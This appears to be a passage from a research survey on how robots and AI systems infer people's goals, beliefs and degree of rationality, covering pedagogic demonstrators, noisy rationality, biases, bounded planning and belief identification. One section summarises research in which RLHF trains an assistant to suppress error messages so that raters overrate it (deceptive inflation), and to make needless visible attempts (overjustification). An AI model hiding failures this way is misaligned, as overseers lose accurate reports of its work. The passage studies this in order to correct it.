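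The task probably explains much of this null result. In this grid, a participant who stepped around the robot still had to head for the right square, and both methods had identified the goal with near certainty by the time the participant got close to it. A harder test would be a room with tea next to the arm and coffee on the far side. Someone who wanted tea but distrusted the arm might settle for coffee, and a robot that modeled itself as a fixed obstacle would infer that they preferred coffee. Second-order inference could in principle correct this mistake, but the study provides no evidence that it would.

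### People who act to inform the robot

Participants in that study had no reason to care how the robot interpreted their movements. But someone who knows that a robot is learning from them may choose actions for what they will teach it. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, call this person pedagogic, and call someone who just pursues the goal literal. A literal robot assumes that the person is literal, a pedagogic robot assumes that the person is pedagogic, and either can be wrong.

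In one example, a robot knows that walking on the pavement is fine but not whether walking on the grass is. If the grass is fine too, a literal person walks on each equally often, but a pedagogic person always walks on the grass to show that it is allowed. Suppose the robot starts at 50% and sees someone on the pavement. It lowers the probability that the grass is allowed to 33% if it assumes the person is literal, and to zero if it assumes the person is pedagogic. A robot that mistakes a literal person for a pedagogic one therefore rules out something that still has a one-in-three chance of being true, while the opposite mistake only means that the robot learns less than it could have.

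Milli and Dragan prove that a similar asymmetry holds in any task where the person and the robot share the same payoff, such as the accuracy of the robot's inference. With H for the person, R for the robot, 0 for literal and 1 for pedagogic, the payoffs U rank as follows:

U(H₁, R₁) ≥ U(H₁, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₁)

The first and last inequalities hold because the pedagogic robot is by definition the best response to a pedagogic person, and the literal robot is the best response to a literal one. The middle inequality holds because a pedagogic person teaches a literal robot at least as well as a literal person does. Treating a literal person as pedagogic is therefore never better than treating a pedagogic person as literal, and may be worse.

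The researchers checked this on data from an earlier experiment by Mark Ho and colleagues. Sixty people moved through grids with tiles of three colours. Each colour was either safe or took away two points, so there were eight possible reward functions. Some participants played only for their own points. Others knew that another person would learn from their moves, and they earned a bonus based on how well that person did.

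As the theory predicts, the pedagogic robot did significantly worse with literal people than the literal robot did with pedagogic people. But the literal robot also did slightly better than the pedagogic robot with people who were trying to teach, although this difference wasn't significant. That shouldn't happen if the pedagogic robot's model of a teacher is right. The model came from cognitive science, and its parameters had been chosen to match these same demonstrations.

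One reason is that not everyone who is asked to teach does so the way the model expects. The literal model was the better fit for 89.7% of the people playing for themselves, but the pedagogic model was the better fit for only 70.0% of those teaching. When Milli and Dragan simulated teachers who followed the pedagogic model 70% of the time, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed. This can't be the whole explanation, because even at 90% the pedagogic robot would have beaten the literal one. Real teachers must also depart from the model in ways nobody has identified.

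A mixture of the literal and pedagogic models predicted teachers' actions much better than either did alone, but using it did not make the pedagogic robot any better at inferring the reward. Milli and Dragan prove that a model can be better at predicting actions and worse at inferring goals. In their example, the better predictor matches the frequency of each action exactly. It is worse at inferring goals because the robot assumes two goals are equally likely when one is twice as common in the data, and the other model's errors happen to compensate for this. The example therefore depends on the robot having a bad prior, which a robot in someone's home could easily have.

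Milli and Dragan conclude that it may be safer to build literal robots. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, show that a literal robot can leave a person with no way to correct it. In their example, a person and a robot take turns adding blocks to a stack of two blocks. A wide shape needs two more blocks at the side, and a tall shape needs one at the side and one on top.

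Suppose the person adds a block at the side. Someone who wants the wide shape has to do this, but someone who wants the tall shape does it half the time, because they can add their two blocks in either order. If the robot's initial probability for the wide shape is b, a literal robot can raise it to at most

2b / (1 + b)

even if it assumes that the person never makes a mistake. With b = 0.2, this limit is one third, so the robot still expects the tall shape and puts its own block on top. If the person had put theirs on top, the robot would have put its block at the side. They end up with the tall shape either way, and the same thing happens whenever b is below one third.

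Lazarski and Fernández Fisac instead propose a "pragmatic" robot, which corresponds to Milli and Dragan's pedagogic one. It assumes the person is dealing with a literal robot that sometimes makes mistakes. A person who wants the tall shape will start on top, because that shows the literal robot exactly what they want, while starting at the side would make it more likely to add another block there. So only someone who wants the wide shape has a reason to start at the side. For any nonzero b, the pragmatic robot approaches certainty that someone who does so wants the wide shape as the person's β rises. With b = 0.2 and a β of 1 for the literal robot, the paper's formulas give the wide shape a probability of 95% if the person's β is 10, but only 31% if it is 1.

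Someone who wants the tall shape can signal this by starting on top, and loses nothing by doing so. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that if this kind of reasoning gives every goal its own signal, and the person loses nothing by giving it, a single round of reasoning produces the best possible strategy for the pair. The robot can compute this strategy about as quickly as it could plan for a goal it already knew. The method doesn't yet cover tasks in which the same action is the best signal for several goals.

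This result is consistent with Milli and Dragan's ranking. Suppose that one person in five wants the wide shape, the robot knows this, and neither side makes mistakes. The pair then builds the right shape this often:

| | Literal person | Pedagogic person |
|---|---|---|
| Literal robot | 80% | 80% |
| Pragmatic robot | 60% | 100% |

The pragmatic robot fails when a literal person wants the tall shape and happens to start at the side, but the literal robot fails everyone who wants the wide shape, whatever they do. Milli and Dragan care most about how badly things go when the robot is wrong about the person, whereas Lazarski and Fernández Fisac care about whether the person can get what they want at all. A pragmatic robot is the better choice if people can learn how it interprets their actions. The 2026 paper tests its method only in a simulation of this example, so whether people would learn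 this is still unknown.

### Rating work that people can only partly see

Developers often train AI systems with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare examples of a system's behaviour and the system learns a reward function from their choices. But raters can judge only what they believe the system did. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) examines what happens when raters see only part of the system's behaviour.

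In one example, an assistant installs graphics drivers and can then try to install CUDA, a software package that needs those drivers. The rater sees only a log. The assistant can suppress error messages so that a failed attempt leaves the same log as no attempt. The rater values the drivers alone at 1 and both installations together at 11. A failed CUDA installation brings the total to −4, or to −5 if the assistant hides the error.

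Suppose that half of all attempts succeed. When the log doesn't mention CUDA, the rater thinks it equally likely that the assistant never tried and that it hid a failure, so they value this log at (1 − 5) / 2 = −2. The assistant's three options then have these average values:

| What the assistant does after installing the drivers | True value | Value as the rater sees it |
|---|---|---|
| Stops | 1 | −2 |
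| Tries to install CUDA and shows any error | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Tries to install CUDA and hides any error | 3 | 4.5 |

Standard RLHF assumes that the rater saw everything, so it treats the last column as what the rater wants. The assistant then learns to hide its errors, even though each rating is right given what the rater believes. In this example, the assistant would learn to show its errors only if the rater were more than 83% sure that a silent log meant a hidden failure.

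But a suspicious rater can cause a different problem. Suppose that only 10% of attempts succeed, so the assistant should stop after installing the drivers, and that the rater is 90% sure a silent log hides a failure. The rater therefore values stopping at −4.4. The assistant learns to make a visible attempt, which has a true value of −2.5, to avoid appearing to hide a failure.

Lang and colleagues call the first problem deceptive inflation and the second overjustification. They prove that if standard RLHF selects a behaviour that isn't the best, at least one of the two is present, provided that what happens completely determines what the rater sees. Both come from the rater's beliefs about the assistant. If the rater knew exactly how the assistant tended to behave and reasoned perfectly, their errors would cancel out on average, and RLHF would learn the right values.

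If the system knows what raters believe, it can use those beliefs to interpret their choices:

P(rater prefers log 1 to log 2) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × (E₁ − E₂)))

E₁ and E₂ are the average values of what the rater thinks might have happened, given each log. Lang and colleagues tested the new method with a simulated rater in four cases where standard RLHF had failed. It found the best behaviour in three, though the researchers attributed one of these successes to luck.

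It failed in the case in the table above. A successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the assistant was set to hide errors, so the ratings show only an average of what those two outcomes are worth to the rater. A reward function that assigns an enormous value to succeeding with errors hidden can fit every rating, as long as it assigns a low enough value to succeeding with errors visible. More ratings would never rule it out, because the rater can't tell the two outcomes apart.

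Lang and colleagues prove that when no such ambiguity exists, a small enough error in the system's model of the rater's beliefs causes only a small error in the inferred values. The system still needs a model of how likely the rater considers every possible sequence of events, and they acknowledge that people don't form beliefs in such detail.

Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, assume instead that raters think in terms of features, such as whether a piece of code is valid or secure. They recall an early experiment in which raters watched a video of a simulated robot hand meant to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball, but raters approved because they thought it had grasped the ball. Given the raters' beliefs, a system could infer that they wanted the ball grasped, not that they liked seeing the hand in front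 of it.

The model calculates a rating by multiplying each feature's value to the rater by how strongly the rater believes the feature is present, then adding the results. Given the ratings and the strengths of these beliefs, the system can solve for the values, then apply them to the features that are actually present.

Suppose a rater gives 5 to a valid piece of code, but misses a security flaw in it. If they never notice a flaw in any of the examples, their ratings don't depend on how much they dislike flaws, so the system could infer any value for flaws, even a positive one. Now suppose they also rate another valid piece of code, spot the flaw in it, and give it −3. The system can infer that a flaw is worth −8 to them, and that the code they gave 5 should also have been rated −3.

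The ambiguity is certain to disappear if the raters' beliefs about the examples they see are varied enough. This means that the true features of anything the system might do can be written as a weighted sum of the features that raters thought they saw. Raters can make many mistakes and still meet this condition, but they have to recognise each important kind of flaw at least some of the time. This is a serious limitation because Lang and Forré want to help people supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, and such systems may make mistakes that no rater can recognise. Other knowledge of what people value can sometimes resolve the remaining ambiguity.

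The system also needs information about which flaws the raters missed. Lang and Forré don't expect anyone to write down an exact model of a rater's beliefs, so they require only a broader model that "covers" the true one, meaning that it can reproduce every combination of true values and ratings that the true model allows. If the broader model leaves no ambiguity, the system will still infer the right values.

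They suggest building such a model from the internal representations of a large AI model, because researchers have found that linear maps can turn those representations into concepts people recognise. They haven't tested this idea. A broader model is more likely to cover what raters believe, but it always leaves at least as much ambiguity as the true model, and often more.

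## What it means to model a person as rational

"Rational" can mean that a person's beliefs are right, or that they act well on the beliefs they have. Someone who misses the swap of the tea and coffee and walks to the cupboard for tea is acting sensibly on a false belief, so they are rational only in the second sense. Someone who watched the swap but goes there absent-mindedly is rational only in the first. Researchers don't always separate the two. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan call people irrational if they would do worse than the best policy for at least one possible reward function, so a costly false belief is enough to make someone irrational. Zhu and colleagues describe someone who acts as well as possible on a faulty memory as internally rational.

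Even a robot that knows exactly what a person believes needs a model of how well the person acts on those beliefs. Most methods use noisy rationality, which allows only random errors. Looser models also allow for biases, short-sighted plans and habits.

### What β does

For a choice between two actions, noisy rationality comes down to

P(better action) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × gap))

where the gap is the difference in value between them. With a gap of 1, a person picks the better action 62% of the time at β = 0.5 and 95% of the time at β = 3. The size of the gap matters as much as β does. If the better action is better by only 0.1, a person with a β of 3 picks it just 57% of the time. Expensive errors are therefore rare and cheap ones common, which is much of the model's appeal.

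The model works well when errors really are slips. Suppose someone wants tea, knows where it is, and goes to the wrong place once in twenty trips. At β = 3, each correct trip multiplies the robot's odds that they want tea by 20 and the slip divides them by 20, so one correct trip cancels the slip.

It works badly when an error has a cause that lasts. In the tea and coffee example, the robot knows about the swap, assumes the person does too, and starts with a probability of 0.8 that they want tea. The table shows how its conclusion depends on β:

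| β | Chance of picking an action that is better by 1 | Probability of tea after one trip to the cupboard | Trips that overturn prior odds of 1000 to 1 for tea |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.80 | No number |
| 0.5 | 62% | 0.71 | 14 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.60 | 7 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.17 | 3 |
| 6 | 99.8% | 0.01 | 2 |

At β = 0.5 the probability of tea is 0.71, far better than 0.17 but still below the 0.8 the robot started with. As long as the robot judges the trip by its own map, it does best at β = 0, where it learns nothing. Assuming more noise limits the error but doesn't correct it. It also means the robot learns less when the person is well informed. If nobody had swapped anything, one trip to the cupboard would raise the probability of tea to 0.99 at β = 3, but only to 0.87 at β = 0.5.

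Repetition makes the error much worse. Suppose the person sets off for the cupboard three times, but the phone always rings before they open it, so they never discover the swap. At β = 3, each trip multiplies the odds against tea by exp(3), or about 20. The three trips together multiply them by about 8,100, which turns odds of 1000 to 1 for tea into about 8 to 1 against it.

This happens because noisy rationality treats each error as independent. Three independent errors in a row would have a probability of about 1 in 9,400, so the robot infers that the person wants coffee instead. But the person made only one mistake, about where the tea was, and acted on it three times. A lower β delays the robot's wrong conclusion but doesn't prevent it.

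### Losing confidence in a prediction

A robot doesn't have to fix β in advance. In *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018) had a robot estimate β continuously while watching someone walk. A low β usually means that the person is erratic, but they took it to mean that the robot's model explains the person badly, whatever the reason. They call β "model confidence".

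The robot is a small quadcopter that shares a room with a walking person. It assumes the person wants to reach a goal by the shortest path, so it calculates the value of a step by adding the step's length to the distance left afterwards and making the total negative. If the person is five metres from the goal, a one-metre step sideways adds about 1.1 metres to the journey. That step is about 59,000 times less likely than a step straight ahead at β = 10, but only about 5% less likely at β = 0.05.

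The robot keeps a probability for each of about ten values of β and updates them by Bayes' rule after every step the person takes. It also lets these probabilities drift slowly back towards equality, so old observations count for less. It predicts where the person might go by averaging over the values of β, and rejects any flight path if it estimates the chance of a collision at any moment to be above 1%. When confidence falls, the predictions spread out and the robot keeps further away.

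The robot's confidence falls faster than it recovers. Suppose, for simplicity, that β is either 0.5 or 3, and each step is either right or worse by 1. A bad step multiplies the odds of the low value by about 8, while a good step divides them by only about 1.5, so it takes about five good steps to undo one bad one. This suits a robot that has to avoid people, because needless caution does less harm than misplaced confidence.

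*Analyzing Human Models that Adapt Online* (2021) examines how long a predictor of this kind takes to detect that its model can't explain a person's behaviour, and finds that detection is harder if the robot starts with an optimistic prior. In the simplified example, a robot that starts undecided needs one bad step to judge the low value of β more likely, while a robot that starts 99% sure that β is 3 needs three bad steps.

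Fisac and colleagues recorded 48 walks by 16 people and replayed them to a simulated quadcopter. They compared a robot that estimated β with one that fixed it at 0.05 and one that fixed it at 10. When people walked straight to a goal on the robot's list, all three did about equally well. In another set of walks, people had to avoid a coffee spill that wasn't in the robot's model. The robot that estimated β almost always kept a safe distance and generally stayed further from the person than the other two did. It reached its own goal sooner as well. When people walked to a place that wasn't on the robot's list of goals, all three kept similar distances, but the robot that estimated β finished several seconds faster.

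In the spill example, the person knows more than the robot. The robot never detects the spill, or even that the person has seen something. It detects only that its predictions have stopped working, which is enough for it to keep out of the person's way. However, the recorded people couldn't react to the quadcopter, and the method assumes that people don't react to the robot.

*Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation* (Lu, Bui and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of the method in a room with up to five real people. The robot estimates β and the goal together, and represents possible futures by simulating thousands of walkers in parallel on a graphics processor. It can update its prediction for one person 125 times a second. At first it was too cautious around groups, because the predictions filled most of the free space. The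 researchers fixed this by ruling out sudden fast movement by anyone who was standing still. Some near misses still occurred, which the researchers attribute to tracking errors and to mismatches between the model and the people. They also noticed that people often changed course in response to the robot.

A falling β is a useful warning only if no goal on the robot's list explains the behaviour. In the spill test, no goal made the detour efficient, so confidence dropped. In the kitchen, wanting coffee would explain every trip to the cupboard. Suppose the robot thinks β is equally likely to be 0.5 or 3, starts with an 80% probability that the person wants tea, and sees them go to the cupboard by mistake three times. The probability of tea falls to 16%, while the probability that β is 3 rises from 50% to 65%, so the repeated mistake makes the robot more confident in its model of the person.

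This matters more when the robot is learning what to do than when it is only avoiding someone. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020) applies the idea of model confidence to this harder problem, where people show the robot a task or push its arm to correct it. Low confidence suggests that the robot's list of possible objectives lacks the one the person has in mind, though high confidence doesn't prove that the list contains it.

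### A different β for each judgement

People aren't equally reliable in everything they do, so a robot can also vary β from one choice to the next. Horter and colleagues do this for the comparisons that train language models, using a language model as a judge of whether each comparison looks biased. If D is the judge's estimate of the probability that it does, then

β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k × (θ − D)))

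Here θ is the level of suspicion at which β falls to one half, and k sets how sharply β falls. For example, with made-up values of k = 10 and θ = 0.5, β is 0.95 for a judgement with D = 0.2 and 0.05 for one with D = 0.8.

The judge assesses both the question and the answer the person chose. One of their examples is a well-known puzzle about Linda, a former student activist. Most people say that Linda is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, which is impossible, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. If β depended only on the question, the system would also discount correct answers.

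Horter and colleagues tested the method on a dataset of about 29,000 questions covering 29 biases. They simulated biased raters by marking the biased answer as preferred three times out of four. A small language model gave the unbiased answer 42.4% of the time before training. After training on these preferences, it did so about 1.8% of the time with a fixed β and 67.6% of the time with β set for each judgement.

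They tried several fixed values of β, but none could have helped much. If raters prefer the biased answer three to one, the reward difference that best fits their choices is ln 3 / β in favour of the biased answer. Lowering β from 1 to 0.1 raises this difference from 1.1 to 11 but doesn't change its sign. When β varies, the unbiased answer gets the higher reward if the judgements favouring it have a β more than three times as high as the others. The method therefore depends on how well the judge recognises the bias. For the 21 biases that the judge recognised more than 85% of the time, the share of unbiased answers was over 80 percentage points higher than with a fixed β. For the four that it recognised less than 55% of the time, the gain was at most one percentage point.

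These questions have correct answers, and the researchers knew which answer was biased because they had created the preferences. Real raters also disagree about matters of taste, and a judge could mistake an unusual taste for a bias.

A person can also be reliable about one aspect of a choice and careless about another. Merker and colleagues therefore give each feature its own β when the robot asks a person to compare two movements:

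P(choose A) ∝ exp( Σ βᵢ × wᵢ × φᵢ(A) )

Here φᵢ(A) measures feature i of movement A, such as its distance from the laptop, and wᵢ is how much the person cares about that feature. A βᵢ of zero means the person paid no attention to the feature, so their choice is no evidence of how much they care about it. The robot also tells people which features to look at, and sets βᵢ to zero for the rest. In a user study, this guidance improved what the robot learned, and so did starting from a prior that left open how much people cared about the features they had neglected. Each helped more when combined with the other.

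Lowering β only makes the robot ignore evidence. If it knew how a person's judgement goes wrong, it could learn from the mistake.

### Biases and ignorance

Someone who smokes every day but wishes they could quit isn't making random errors. A robot that treats the wish as noise may predict the next cigarette very well and still be wrong about what the person values. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, use this example to argue for building specific biases into the model. They chose hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward d steps away counts for only

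1 / (1 + k × d)

of its full value. This discount falls steeply at first and then flattens out, so people can change their minds as a reward gets close. Suppose k is 1, a donut is worth 6 and a meal at a vegetarian café is worth 10. From a point where the donut shop is six steps away and the café eight, the donut counts for 0.86 and the café for 1.11, so the person sets off for the café. At the door of the donut shop, the donut counts for its full 6, while the café, two steps further on, counts for 3.33. The person goes in and buys a donut.

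Evans and colleagues distinguish people who foresee that they will give in to temptation from people who don't. In their example, Alice takes the shortest path to the café, passes a donut shop on the way, and gives in. Beth wants the same things but knows her weakness, so she takes a longer route. A model that allows only random errors would explain both routes badly, because Alice walks past a nearer donut shop at the start and Beth's route is longer than necessary.

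Their observer jointly infers a person's preferences, their beliefs about which shops are open, whether they discount in this way and foresee it, and how noisy their choices are. In one test, the same person chose the donut shop twice and the café once, taking the long way round to the café. The observer gave a probability of 0.59 that the person preferred the café. When the model left out the bias, the observer inferred that the person preferred donuts and attributed the café visit to noise.

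Fifty people saw the same three episodes, and 54% of them thought the person preferred the café. This shows that many people don't simply take the more frequent choice to be the preferred one. The margin of error is 7 points either way, so the result doesn't show that most people would agree with the model.

The same route can also suggest a bias or a false belief, depending on what the observer already knows. In one experiment, 120 participants knew that the walker had accurate information and had seen signs that the walker preferred the café. They rated explanations based on temptation highest. In another, participants had no such background, and the noodle shop on Beth's route was closed. They rated explanations based on false beliefs or ordinary preferences higher than those based on temptation. For example, Beth might have taken the long way because she thought the noodle shop was open.

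The approach can handle both senses of rationality together, but only for biases that somebody has thought to include and has modelled in the right form. Alice's behaviour makes sense only if she values the café more than the donut, but not by enough to resist the donut.

### Planning a few steps ahead

People also fail because planning is hard. In a puzzle called Doors, Keys and Gems, a figure in a maze tries to collect one of three gems. Each key opens one door and then disappears. Suppose the figure wants the red gem, which is behind two doors, and uses its key on the first door without collecting the other keys it needs. It can no longer reach the gem.

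As soon as the figure opens the first door, people who watch this conclude that it wants the red gem. An observer that assumes noisy rationality instead lowers the probability of the red gem and raises that of the yellow gem, which the figure can still reach without a key. It does so because it values an action by how the task will end, and opening the door leads to a very bad outcome for anyone who wants the red gem.

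Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, replace the person who has thought everything through with one who plans as they go:

1. The person draws a random budget, which limits how many situations they consider before acting.
2. They search for a path to the goal, usually considering the most promising situations first.
3. When the budget runs out, they carry out the plan they have, even if it stops short of the goal.
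4. At the end of that plan, or if something unexpected happens, they plan again.

During the search, the modeled person considers a situation next with probability proportional to exp(−f / γ), where f is the cost of getting there plus a rough estimate of the cost that remains. A higher γ makes the search more random. If the estimate measures distance through the maze but ignores the doors, the person will often head for the gem and forget about the keys.

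The observer keeps a set of guesses, each with a goal and a partial plan. It extends a plan only when the person has acted beyond the end of it, and drops guesses that fit the person's actions badly. This takes much less computation, because the observer doesn't have to solve the whole maze for every goal in advance. In the key puzzle, it took about 3 seconds to start, compared with 55 minutes for a standard version of Bayesian IRL, which even then hadn't found a usable solution.

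In a pilot study with eight people and ten walks, the observer's inferences had a correlation of 0.89 with people's judgements, compared with 0.51 for an observer that assumed noisy rationality. The second observer had an unfair advantage, because the researchers let it see the walks in advance to make its calculation feasible. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also tested the method on the moves of five real people, who may not have planned the way the model assumes. Three quarters of the way through the moves, the method ranked the true goal first 79% of the time in the key puzzle, which had three possible goals, and 73% of the time in a spelling puzzle with five.

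*Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (Alanqary, Lin and colleagues, 2021) added slips in carrying out actions and muddled goals. In the spelling puzzle, for example, a figure trying to spell "pear" with stacked blocks may temporarily aim for "paer". People recognise the intended word once all its letters are in the stack, even though the order is wrong. In the key puzzle, where the researchers left out muddled goals, the model's correlation with the judgements of 18 people was 0.87. It did best on failed or inefficient plans. On walks whose only mistakes were a few false steps, it did slightly worse than models with only random errors, so those simpler models still work well for simple slips.

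Both papers relax the assumption that people plan well, but Alanqary and colleagues still assume that the figure and the observer share a model of the world. Someone who uses their only key on the first door may have planned badly, or they may have thought the second door was unlocked. The observer can consider only the first explanation. It will probably still infer the right gem, because both explanations imply the same one. But a robot meant to help would have to know whether to remind the person about the keys or tell them about the lock.

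People have limited memory as well as a limited capacity to plan. According to Zhu and colleagues, Jacob, Gupta and Andreas proposed in 2023 to explain irrational behaviour by a limited budget for inference. Zhu and colleagues themselves model a limited memory. More time to think would help someone with a small planning budget, while someone who has forgotten where they left their phone needs a reminder.

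### Learned planners and lasting habits

A designer can't list every bias in advance, so a natural idea is to learn the planner, the whole process that turns goals into actions, from data. Shah and colleagues tried this with neural networks in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference* (2019). Chan, Critch and Dragan report that the benefit over assuming noisy rationality was very limited, which Shah and colleagues attributed to the learned planner being brittle compared with exact planning. *Supervised Reward Inference* later used no explicit planner.

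In 2022, Laidlaw and Dragan also assumed that better behaviour is more likely, but they applied this to whole policies rather than single actions. In their model, a person's habits are chosen at random, and the person then keeps them.

This changes the repetition calculation. Suppose that 4.7% of people who want tea have a habit of going to the wrong place, and the rest always go to the right one. The first trip to the cupboard divides the odds for tea by 20, as before, so prior odds of 1000 to 1 fall to 50 to 1. The second and third trips don't change the odds further, because someone with the habit would make them anyway. If the errors were independent, three trips would have made coffee more likely than tea. The robot can also predict that the person will go to the cupboard tomorrow without concluding that they want coffee. But it doesn't learn the cause of the habit, which could be a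 false belief or absent-mindedness.

Habits also change as people learn. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) points out that work on learning how people act suboptimally, including Laidlaw and Dragan's, assumes a fixed policy. One of its examples is someone who tries many kinds of film before finding out that they like thrillers. An observer that assumed the early choices reflected the person's tastes would infer tastes the person doesn't have.

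How much the observer can learn depends on what it assumes about the learner. Suppose it assumes only that the learner's average loss, compared with always making the best choice, shrinks towards zero. In the simplest case, where the same options are always available, the observer can guess that the learner's latest choice is the best one. If the learner loses a total of f in reward, the observer's guesses lose at most f + 1. For example, if the learner loses 100 over 10,000 choices, the guesses lose at most about 0.01 per choice.

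But this observer can't learn how much better the best option is. Someone who settles on thrillers and never watches anything else might like comedies almost as much or not at all. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that for any method of estimating the rewards, there is some learner of this kind for which the average error doesn't shrink.

The observer can do better if the person is noisily rational about estimates that gradually become correct. It counts how often the person chooses each option and finds the rewards that would produce those frequencies. Over time, the observer's average error falls to zero. This result requires the observer to know β, and it doesn't apply to someone who never finds out that the tea has moved, because their estimates don't become correct.

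### When irrational behaviour is informative

Noise helps the observer in that last result because it makes how often a person picks an option depend on how strongly they prefer it. Someone who always makes the best choice picks tea every time, whether they like it slightly more than coffee or much more. With β = 1, a noisily rational person picks tea 62% of the time if they like it more by 0.5, and 95% of the time if they like it more by 3. Chan, Critch and Dragan prove that noisy choices can be more informative than perfectly rational ones by an arbitrarily large amount. They construct choices between two actions for which perfectly rational behaviour reveals nothing about which of many reward functions a person has, while the exact probabilities of a noisily rational person's choices identify the reward function completely. A real observer would have to estimate those probabilities from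 a limited number of choices.

They then asked whether systematic errors can help in the same way. They simulated eight types of irrationality by changing one part of the planning equation at a time. Some simulated people chose noisily or looked only a few steps ahead. Others overestimated their control over events (the illusion of control), expected good outcomes too often (optimism), or felt losses more strongly than gains. The illusion of control and optimism alter the transition function, so they are false beliefs rather than failures to act well.

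The simulated people acted in 20 small random worlds, with 64 possible reward functions in each. When the robot knew the exact type and degree of irrationality, seven of the eight types of irrationality could make its inferences better than perfect rationality did, all except the one based on how people weigh gains and losses. These are best-case results, because the researchers compared the best degree of each type, and extreme degrees often made inference worse.

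In a driving simulation, a driver who planned fewer steps ahead drove worse but revealed more about their goals. The driver had one of four possible reward functions, which differed in how much speed mattered. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged into the next lane in much the same way under all four. A driver who planned only three or five steps ahead also merged if speed mattered little, but went off the road to overtake if it mattered a lot. The robot typically gave the true reward function a probability of about 50% when the driver planned three steps ahead. When the driver planned seven, the probability was typically about 25%, which is no better than guessing.

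But the robot has to know that the driver is short-sighted. If it wrongly assumes the driver is noisily rational, its inferences from watching could be less accurate than its prior.

A rough model may be enough to avoid this. A robot that knew the type of irrationality but had its degree wrong often still did much better than one that assumed noisy rationality. For short-sightedness, even the type could be slightly wrong. The robot sometimes assumed that simulated people steadily discounted the future when they actually ignored everything beyond a fixed number of steps, or the other way round. Both mistakes did less harm than treating short-sightedness as noise. But each person in these experiments had a single bias, and the robot knew at least roughly which one before it began to watch.

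## Whether behaviour can settle beliefs, goals and rationality at once

Most of the methods above infer beliefs from a known goal, or a goal from assumed beliefs, and nearly all assume some model of how well the person plans. If the person's beliefs, goal and planning ability are all unknown, very different explanations can fit the same behaviour exactly.

Suppose someone takes an umbrella whenever the chance of rain, multiplied by the harm of getting wet, is greater than the bother of carrying it. They would take it whenever the bother is less than 2 if they think the chance is 10% and put the harm at 20, or if they think the chance is 50% and put the harm at 4. An observer could offer them lighter and heavier umbrellas many times without finding out whether they expect rain or hate getting wet. Assuming that the person is noisily rational wouldn't help, because the difference in value between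 taking the umbrella and leaving it is the same in both cases.

The observer would learn more on a day when it is already pouring. The person can see the rain, so the most bother they will put up with equals the harm, which is either 20 or 4. But this assumes that they have noticed the rain and that they mind getting wet as much as on any other day.

### Bets and beliefs

Decision theorists call this difficulty the problem of state-dependent utility. Bets can measure a person's beliefs only if money is worth the same to them whichever outcome occurs. Someone who would rather have $10 if it rains than $10 if it stays dry may think rain is more likely, or may value money more when it rains.

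Tsakas (2023), in *Belief identification by proxy*, states the problem in general form. Let μ(s) be the probability that a person gives to a state of the world s, and let u(s) be the value they place on an outcome in that state. Now take any other belief, μ′, that gives every state some probability, and rescale the values:

u′(s) = u(s) × μ(s) / μ′(s)

If we change the probability we think a person assigns to each state, and rescale the values in that state so that probability times value stays the same, we predict all the same choices. For example, if we raise the chance of rain from 10% to 50%, we divide the harm of getting wet by five.

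In Tsakas's main example, a woman's husband is paralysed by a neurological illness and may recover within a year. Suppose she is indifferent about buying insurance that costs $10,000 and pays out $100,000 if he doesn't recover. If money is worth the same to her whether or not he recovers, she must think he has a 90% chance of recovery. If it is worth twice as much when he is well, because they can spend it together, her indifference means she thinks the chance is 82%.

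The error can be much larger. Baccelli (2015), in *Do bets reveal beliefs?*, imagines an outsider who wants to forecast an election in a remote country and watches how a local expert bets. The expert is sure that a certain candidate will win, but she thinks his victory would be such a disaster that no winnings would matter to her if it happened. She does better to bet on his defeat, so the outsider wrongly concludes that she expects him to lose. Baccelli argues that choices alone can't solve the problem and that an observer also needs to know people's preferences about hypothetical situations. Leonard Savage, whose theory underlies this way of measuring beliefs, knew of the difficulty. According to Tsakas, he wrote in a letter that he was "willing to live with it until something better comes along".

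Tsakas proposes a remedy that uses only real bets, but on a different question. Suppose the husband joins a drug trial where he has an equal chance of getting the drug or a placebo. Once his wife knows whether he has recovered, she doesn't care which he took, so money is worth the same to her either way. Her bets can therefore reveal how likely she thinks it is that he took the drug, both if he recovers and if he doesn't.

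Suppose, for illustration, that these are 60% and 30%. Their weighted average is the known 50% only if she thinks his chance of recovery in the trial is two thirds. Her chance of recovery for a patient on the placebo is then 0.4 × 0.667 / 0.5, or 53%, which is also what she would have believed his chance was without the trial. The calculation works only if she thinks the drug makes a difference. It still requires an assumption about what she cares about, but that assumption is much more plausible than assuming her husband's recovery wouldn't change what money is worth to her.

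### Planners and reward functions

In all these examples the person acts perfectly rationally on their beliefs and values. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, let rationality vary as well. They describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p, which turns any reward function into a policy. The planner includes everything that comes between wanting and doing, such as biases, forgetfulness and false beliefs. They also suppose that the observer already knows the person's whole policy, π, and so knows what the person would do in every situation. More watching therefore can't help. The observer's task is to find the right "compatible" pair among all those that produce the policy:

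p(R) = π

Their first theorem is that every reward function belongs to some compatible pair. The one-line proof is that, for any policy, there is a planner that produces that policy whatever the reward function is. Someone who goes to the cupboard every morning might want tea, coffee or even to flood the kitchen, if their planner sends them to the cupboard whatever they want.

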